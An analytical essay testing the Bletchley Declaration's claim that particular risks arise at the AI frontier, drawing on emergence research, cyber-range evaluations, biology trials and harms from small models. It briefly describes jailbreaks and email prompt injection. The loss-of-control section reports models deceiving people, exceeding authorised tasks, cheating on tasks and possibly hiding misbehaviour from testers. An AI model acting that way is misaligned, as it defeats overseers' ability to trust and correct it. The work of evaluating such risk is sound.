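# The Bletchley frontier thesis: do particular safety risks arise at the capability frontier?

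## What does the Bletchley Declaration say about frontier AI, and where did the claim come from?

The Bletchley Declaration is an international statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments issued it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United Kingdom chaired the summit, which drew about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the text, including the United States and China, as James and Suleiman reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023). Other signatories included France, Japan, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration sets out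 the signatories' shared views and intentions but places no legal duties on them.

An AI model is a program that acquires its behaviour through training on data, which adjusts numbers called parameters. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many uses. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide variety of tasks and usually build on a foundation model. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, such as predicting protein structures or altering photographs. Smaller models have far fewer parameters than the leading ones and can often run on consumer hardware. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks unaided, that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if people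 lost control of the model.

### The frontier paragraph

The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its fourth paragraph opens with the claim that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The drafters inserted "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" between dashes in the middle of this definition. This is awkward because it is hard to say what it would mean for a protein-structure model to match the capabilities of the best chatbot. The drafters most likely meant to include some narrow systems because they may be dangerous, regardless of how they compare with the most advanced models.

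The signatories then gave two sources of risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, described two ways people could lose control. They could hand important decisions to AI systems and find they cannot take them back, or the systems could act to gain influence and reduce human control. The paper called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed, and many experts thought it very unlikely. The Declaration doesn't mention that dispute, though it says only that substantial risks "may arise".

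The Declaration says these issues exist "in part" because the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The discussion paper explains why. Developers specify a learning process and do not write the resulting behaviour themselves. The resulting model has hundreds of billions of parameters that do not map neatly onto human concepts, so developers can observe what it does but can explain little of how it does it. Prediction is a separate difficulty. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that use the amount of data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) to forecast how well a model will predict the next word. Average performance across many tasks is also fairly predictable, but researchers could not, at least in 2023, predict which specific new abilities a larger model would gain.

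The word "therefore" in the Declaration is too strong, because poor understanding does not always make something hard to predict. Scaling laws, for example, let researchers make forecasts without understanding. Opacity is also not unique to the frontier, since researchers had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models far weaker than the leading ones. The newest models differ because people have had less time to find out what they can do.

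The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They treated disinformation as an existing risk that frontier systems may amplify. The Bletchley Declaration says these models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, but it does not estimate how likely this is. The evidence at the time was thin. The UK government acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk and that studies had not yet controlled for what a person could find with an ordinary web search.

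The Bletchley Declaration addresses other harms in a separate paragraph, just before the one on frontier AI. In it, the signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content, called them "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. The balance between these harms and frontier risks was still disputed. Civil society groups had complained about the summit's priorities in an open letter, and the chair's summary records that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as risks at the frontier.

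### First, gravest or only

"Particular safety risks arise at the frontier" can mean three things. It may mean that dangerous capabilities appear in the most advanced models first and reach other models later. It may also mean that the worst harms AI could do would come from the most advanced models, or that these risks occur only at the frontier.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a leading model gains the ability to plan a serious cyberattack, and a free, downloadable model matches it eighteen months later. The claim about timing was true, but the exclusive claim is now false. Or suppose a narrow biological tool gives dangerous help before any chatbot can. Then the claim about timing is false for that risk, though the gravest dangers might still come from general models.

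The Declaration does not support the reading that these risks arise only at the frontier. Its definition of the frontier includes narrow AI, its third paragraph identifies significant risks in everyday uses of AI, and its passage on cooperation refers to risks "most likely found in relation to frontier AI". The claim that frontier risks are more severe has the best textual support, in the sentence on catastrophic harm and in the statement that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Even here, the signatories did not directly compare frontier AI with other kinds. The claim that the risks appear first at the frontier is only implied. It follows if one assumes that unforeseen abilities will tend to appear in models that can do what no earlier model could. The researchers who had popularized the argument that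 year were more explicit.

### The argument of 2023

The closest forerunner of the Bletchley sentence appeared in May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that in the near term extreme risks would be "especially concentrated on the frontier of AI research and development". By extreme they meant tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They gave two reasons. First, more capable models excel at more tasks and so have more ways to cause harm, which matters a lot for harms so difficult to cause that well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. Second, researchers understand novel models less well. Both reasons reappear in the Bletchley Declaration, but the qualifier "in the near-term" does not. That is a real loss, because the qualifier limited the claim to a period of time.

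In July, seven of the same people and 17 others published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which turned the idea into a case for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models by their danger, as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any deployed model had reached this point yet, so their argument was a forecast, which rests on three problems.

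The first problem, unexpected capabilities, is that a developer may release a model with a dangerous ability it neither sought nor noticed. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cited modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while acknowledging a dispute over whether such jumps are partly an artefact of measurement. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and its abilities can improve after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and access to tools or further training on specialised data can improve its abilities further.

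Another problem is deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant then follows as if they came from its user. Harm often depends on context the developer cannot see, since the same skill can be used to draft a company's internal communications or propaganda.

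In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. This becomes a proliferation problem when developers publish a model, rivals reproduce it or thieves steal it. When Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.

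The three problems make each other worse. A developer who does not know about an ability cannot design a safeguard for it, so safeguards have to work against unknown dangers as well as known ones. If they fail on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can do that once copies have spread, possibly to criminals and hostile governments beyond any regulator's reach. The developer may not discover that a model needed guarding until after giving copies away. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for sensitive sectors, such as policing or infrastructure, would apply too late, and that oversight had to begin during development.

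Only the first of these problems is specific to the frontier. Safeguards can fail and parameters can leak on any model, and if the model is dangerous, the consequences are bad even if it isn't at the frontier. In this argument, the newest models are special because developers may not foresee their dangerous abilities. If developers could forecast those abilities reliably, much of what remained would be a serious but more familiar problem of security and enforcement.

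"Frontier AI Regulation" excludes narrow models from its definition of frontier models "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It reasons that targeted laws can deal with them, since someone who builds a system to find toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens intends the harm or can foresee it, which makes liability easier to establish. The paper does not treat such systems as harmless. As a sign that weapons-related capabilities were starting to emerge, it cites a narrow drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for maximally toxic molecules. Two of its five examples of proliferation, a generator of photorealistic faces and the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, are also narrow. The paper is therefore poor support for the view that severe risks occur only in general-purpose models.

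### How the term reached Bletchley

Governments and companies took up the word within weeks, and its meaning shifted. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that these explicitly targeted models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". The scope clause, which Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* reproduces, gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. Five days later four of the seven companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, neither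 definition covered GPT-4, which was then among the best models available.

UK ministers renamed their Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), its first progress report, gave the reason: systems that approach human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and systems that get better at modelling biology could increase biological ones. The definition of frontier AI that UKTN (2023) reported that day was almost word for word that of Anderljung and colleagues, and it included danger as a criterion. By October the government had changed the definition. Its scope paper for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and the Declaration used this wording.

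When "frontier" meant "possibly very dangerous", the statement that particular risks arise at the frontier was close to true by definition. Changing the meaning to "most capable" made it a claim about the world, which evidence can count against.

The scope paper also shows how the summit came to focus on misuse and loss of control. The government judged that a small set of harms was "most likely to be realised at the frontier", or in a few cases through very specific narrow systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and to domestic policy. It conceded that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. The discussion paper set aside AlphaFold and other narrow systems, but returned to them in discussing biology. Narrow design tools, often open source, could already generate simple new proteins, and a general-purpose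 model could operate them for people who lacked the skill, so the risk would come from the two combined.

### A moving frontier and a fixed level of danger

A week before the summit, Toner and Fist separated the two meanings in *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), a summary of workshops with supporters and sceptics of regulation. In the first sense, frontier models are those at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the category changes as the field advances. It may be "thin", covering only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, or "thicker", including some that are slightly behind. In the second sense, a frontier model is any model above a certain threshold of riskiness, and that threshold stays fixed as the field advances.

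A model can drop out of the moving frontier without becoming less dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues imagined a general-purpose assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give. On its release it might be the best model in the world, and so count as frontier AI in both senses. If a dozen models surpass it within two years, it will no longer be at the moving frontier, even one drawn to include several models, but it will still be able to make the same predictions about pathogens. If its parameters are public, it may be more dangerous than at its release, because more people will have copies and will have learned how to strip out the safeguards. A model can also be at the moving frontier but below the fixed level of danger, as Anderljung and colleagues thought the leading models of mid-2023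 were.

Toner and Fist thought the moving definition was more feasible for regulation. In their view, the strongest reason to watch the newest general-purpose models was uncertainty about where they were heading, and a government could begin by requiring information about them. One imperfect way to pick out such models, they noted, was a compute threshold, which applies special rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They left open how to handle narrow systems such as AlphaFold, whose advanced forms could pose serious risks. They also noted that discrimination, disinformation and job displacement do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. They thought governments would probably have to manage all of these risks, though perhaps not within a single regulatory structure.

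## Do dangerous capabilities appear first, and unexpectedly, in the most capable models?

The 2023 argument relied heavily on surprise, but "first" and "unexpectedly" need separate evidence, because an ability could appear first in the most capable model without surprising anyone.

### Forecasting what a larger model can do

A model's overall error falls smoothly with scale, but particular abilities could still improve abruptly. The overall error is an average over billions of next-word predictions in text on all subjects, and very few of those predictions depend on addition. A model could therefore go from hopeless to competent at adding three-digit numbers while the average barely moved.

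*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of apparent examples of emergent abilities, defined as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that could not be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested, using roughly eight times as much compute.

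Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can lower these thresholds, and that other researchers soon produced the ability to follow written instructions, which had been thought to require a large model, in smaller ones. Emergence is therefore evidence that abilities appear first in large models, but not that they will remain limited to them.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The three researchers scored addition problems with partial credit, and Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

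Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the task fails if any step fails. The task then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 11% at *p* = 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. A modest improvement at each step therefore turns a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The relative gain is larger for longer tasks. With 32 steps, the same change from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the success rate from less than 0.1% to about 19%.

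The objection is partly reassuring, since anyone who had measured *p* could have seen the improvement coming. But real harm is often all-or-nothing too. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a file does not get the file. A forecaster also has to know which steps to measure, so this approach doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to test. Wei and colleagues had themselves found gradual gains beneath the flat scores on six tasks, but those gains did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

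Some jumps also appear under finer scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two large sets of exam questions. This probability can rise by any amount, but it still rose sharply only after the average prediction error had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and varied the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting conditions of training. The models' scores on longer numbers fell into two clusters, good and bad, even on a continuous measure. This suggests that a developer could train a model the same way twice and get an ability only once, although these models were far simpler than frontier models.

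In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). Only some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps. The rest were noisy, showed no trend, or had larger models doing worse. Details of the test, such as the number of answer choices, could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues thought that better techniques might eventually overcome these difficulties.

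Forecasting has made some progress since. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to estimate the upper limit of performance for a given amount of initial training compute, rather than a single expected score. An upper limit is useful to a cautious developer because later training can make models with similar initial compute perform very differently. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an internal precursor to predict when models will develop a mechanism for copying patterns from earlier in a text. The forecasting rule was fixed in advance and then applied to ten new training runs of a wider model. All ten results fell within the predicted intervals.

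That is a proper test of a forecast, but the researchers already knew what mechanism to look for. Predicting when a model will be able to break into a company's network is much harder, and the best evidence on how well people make such predictions comes from cybersecurity.

### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, offered only to selected organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

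AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

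The size of this jump depends on how performance is scored, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts, while average progress rose from 16 steps, for the next best model, to 22. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also finished a second network that no earlier model had finished. Neither simulation had defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The April results therefore showed that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

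AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranked the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest AISI had observed, and put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

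Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a similar leap in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose far above their 2025 level after the model's release. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited software project.

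Forecasters therefore misjudged the timing more than the kind of ability. Anyone extending the trend in early 2026 would have expected models this good at building attacks to appear soon. But an error of seven months is still serious for people who have to repair software in that time.

A harder test followed in the autumn on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, discussed the results on 1 December 2026 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) named the two successful models, both from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished,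 and a fault in the test equipment ended its twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both received only the objective and worked out their own route by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

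The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking requests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. One standard Windows protection was off, the software lacked the latest updates, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, though probably not undetected.

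Newer models may have improved least at avoiding detection. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, but success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. Evidently, a model can improve greatly at one part of an attack without improving much at another. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

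The Zero Energy result came sooner than AISI expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). But before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had warned that it could not rule out the model reaching its highest danger level for hacking, which covers models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had therefore seen the danger in a finished model before the public could use it, which is much better than discovering it afterwards but is not the same as predicting it before training.

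These results support the view that the most advanced models gain serious hacking abilities first, at least when models are tested on the whole task. But AISI compared only three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, none of them small. The main challenge to this view came from a test that broke the work into parts.

### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

Stanislav Fort's company AISLE uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised as Mythos Preview's discoveries, isolated the relevant code and showed it to smaller, cheaper models. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Most failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, but one small model recovered the full analysis. Several small models did better than much larger ones on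 a third problem, a piece of code that looked dangerous but was safe.

Fort concluded that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", and that the system around a model matters more than the model. A system that divides a large program into small pieces could use cheap models to inspect all of them. Fort acknowledged that none of the small models had to search a whole program for the flaw, and that none built and ran a working attack.

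Two days after publication, Fort added a test that weakened the result. Six models each examined the FreeBSD code three times before its repair and three times after. Every model reported the flaw in the original code every time, but only one correctly found no flaw in the repaired code in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw in it every time. A model that reported a flaw in any code it was shown would also have succeeded on the original code. In a search of millions of lines of code, so many false alarms could make the findings nearly useless without a good way to check them.

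Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the missing search step with the same two flaws. It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked each model to find the flaw, eight times per flaw. Three of the models were leading commercial ones, and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source. In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times, and never with a complete explanation. Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints".

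That summary is harsher than Semgrep's own figures justify. When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty FreeBSD function, all three commercial models found the flaw in every run, and one of the open-source models found it in seven of eight. This is close to Fort's result. The commercial models also failed on whole files, so the test does not show a wide gap between them and the open-source models. If anything, it suggests that Mythos Preview was ahead of both groups, although Semgrep did not test that model.

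Both companies had a commercial interest in their findings. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort called more important than the model. Semgrep sells software that scans code by fixed rules, and it reported that models did better after such software had picked out suspicious code, a result it called "not unwelcome". The companies' headlines conflict more than their measurements do. Small models can recognise some serious flaws once somebody has narrowed the search, but finding a flaw in a large program, confirming it and building an attack is a longer task, and one weak step can spoil it. The most capable models are the first to do the whole task alone. A skilled person with good software can supply the missing steps for a weaker model, so the most capable models have the largest lead when they work with little human help.

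### Biology

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which made the comparison with ordinary web search that was missing in 2023. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical tasks in a real laboratory with either access to AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

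This trial is better evidence than a written exam, because a model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who then fails to carry it out in the laboratory. The result counts against the fear that the chatbots of 2025 could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might want help with something else.

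Developers have since become more worried about newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for existing weapons. In November Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance before it happened.

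Biological danger may plausibly appear first at the frontier, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in cybersecurity. Developers use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and a cautious developer may act before it has proof, so Anthropic's decision about Opus 5.5 does not show that a novice could make a weapon with it. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot settle the question either, because it tested older models and was not designed to compare strong models with weak ones.

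### Loss of control

A model may be able to cause harm but rarely do so unless someone asks. AISI told the models to attack its simulated networks, so its results measure ability. Loss of control also depends on tendency, meaning how often a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions when nobody wants it to.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards for alignment, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI presumably did not expect this when it planned the release. The case supports the Bletchley Declaration's worry about "unintended issues of control" in the newest models, but it also shows that a developer can find such a problem before release.

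A few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In December the security company Gray Swan published its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line, cheated in 62.8%. Size alone does not explain the ranking, because developers also train their models differently. For example, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs.

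The strongest models did not cheat most, so misbehaviour does not simply grow with ability. A stronger model can find more ways to cheat, but it has less need to, because it can more often do the task honestly. It may also better understand what the user wants. Developers can reduce the tendency to cheat by rewarding honest work and penalising cheating in training, and OpenAI requires a model to pass alignment tests before the company will use it internally. A failure in training can make a very able model behave badly without making it less able, as apparently happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

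Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, examines possible sources of misalignment separately from abilities such as keeping secrets. Those abilities make a model's tendency to misbehave harder to measure, because a model that keeps secrets well may also be good at hiding misbehaviour from its testers. Gray Swan's low rates are reassuring if the models behave the same way outside the tests.

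A low rate of cheating can still carry a high risk. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million. Most of those cases might be trivial, but a model capable of taking over a company's network could do so in one of them, whereas a weaker model could not, even if it cheated far more often.

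## What harm comes from smaller, older and narrow models?

Weaker models can also do harm, and critics of the Bletchley summit thought governments were neglecting this harm. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners released an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American unions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

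Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quoted the letter at length. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from frontier systems, and said the makers of those systems wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people because employers were firing workers by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. They argued that tackling these harms would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

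In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, welcomed the Declaration's global reach but not its emphasis. She told City A.M. that powerful systems of the previous ten years were "already doing real harms" (*'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*).

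Critics made two complaints, which need different evidence. The first is that governments neglected harms that were already happening. This could be true without making the Declaration false, since the signatories never denied those harms. The second is that severe future harms may also come from models outside the frontier, which would count against the frontier claim. Strait's objection is relevant to both, because a model keeps its abilities when newer ones overtake it.

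### Fakes, fraud and persuasion

Many of the letter's examples involve quite simple software. A lender's scoring system can treat people unfairly even if it can do little else, because the harm comes from the lender's reliance on it. Generative models are a better test of the frontier thesis, since a more capable model might plausibly do more damage.

DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Its model was a variant of pix2pix, which runs on ordinary hardware. Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, reports in *Small models, big threats* that people downloaded the app more than 95,000 times in its first week, and that copies appeared elsewhere after the original code repository closed. Criminals have used such images for sextortion, threatening to publish them unless the victim pays. Puri connects DeepNude's clones to the "global financial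 sextortion crisis" that the FBI declared in 2023. That connection is loose because Puri does not separate cases with fake images from cases with real ones, but a fake nude harms the person it shows even if nobody demands money.

Fraudsters can also clone a person's voice from recordings on social media, then ring relatives, pretend to be that person in trouble and ask for money. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 25% of US adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri at one point says this fraud is "affecting" about 25% of Americans, which is a mistake, since many people may know the same victim. The models can be small. In one experiment Puri cites, listeners recognised only about 60% of fake recordings from a collection made with lightweight models, one of which had fewer than ten million parameters.

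Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). According to Puri's summary, open models with only 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human comparison group and as persuasive as many larger models. A propagandist would therefore gain little by using a frontier model to write a single message. A frontier model may help more in long conversations, because it might be better at answering objections.

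Capability matters less for making fakes than for hacking because the tasks are short and the standard is low. Once a model's fakes fool most people, a better model's fakes cannot fool many more.

The critics were therefore right that models far behind the frontier were already causing serious harm, though the total is uncertain. The FBI put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023 and named generative AI as a driver, but investigators rarely disclose which models criminals used, and many of these scams need no AI at all. Even the full $2.9 billion is far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues called extreme, though money is a poor measure of the harm to DeepNude's victims.

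### How much computing does a harmful campaign need?

Puri also tried to measure how fast abilities were reaching cheap hardware, using scores for more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. Each score was an average over six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

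Sizes also fell at the other score levels Puri checked, which ranged from 30% to 50%, so the direction is clear. The rate is less certain, partly because it applies to one fairly modest score, when the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. It also depends on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists added hundreds of small models that passed, Puri's figure would fall even if the smallest model able to pass stayed the same size. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on the tests without making them more useful.

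Puri then estimated how much computing power four harmful campaigns would need if they used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. One was based on a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of the networking company Ubiquiti and took more than $46 million. Another was based on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum in two weeks. The other two were producing 100,000 fake nude images and running a live telephone scam with a cloned voice.

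Puri got the estimates by measuring the processing power and memory traffic needed to generate text, images and speech on one graphics chip, then scaling up to the whole campaign. Puri also randomly varied assumptions such as the number and length of messages, then widened the ranges tenfold in each direction. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten of the data-centre chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

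Nobody ran these campaigns, so the simulation shows only that a lack of computing power would not prevent them. Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough to carry them out. The Ubiquiti scenario also assumes that the criminals already control company email accounts, which may be the hard part. The original fraudsters and botnet operators managed without today's language models. AI would save such people labour, but Puri does not estimate how much more harm they would do with it.

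Predicting the structures of 559 proteins, an ordinary academic job, takes as much computing as generating hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit on computing tight enough to stop fake-content campaigns would stop a great deal of legitimate research first.

### Real attacks with cheap models

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, provides better evidence about actual criminals. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were taking software designed for authorised test attacks and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to commercial models. One such package, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

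None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An attacker could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

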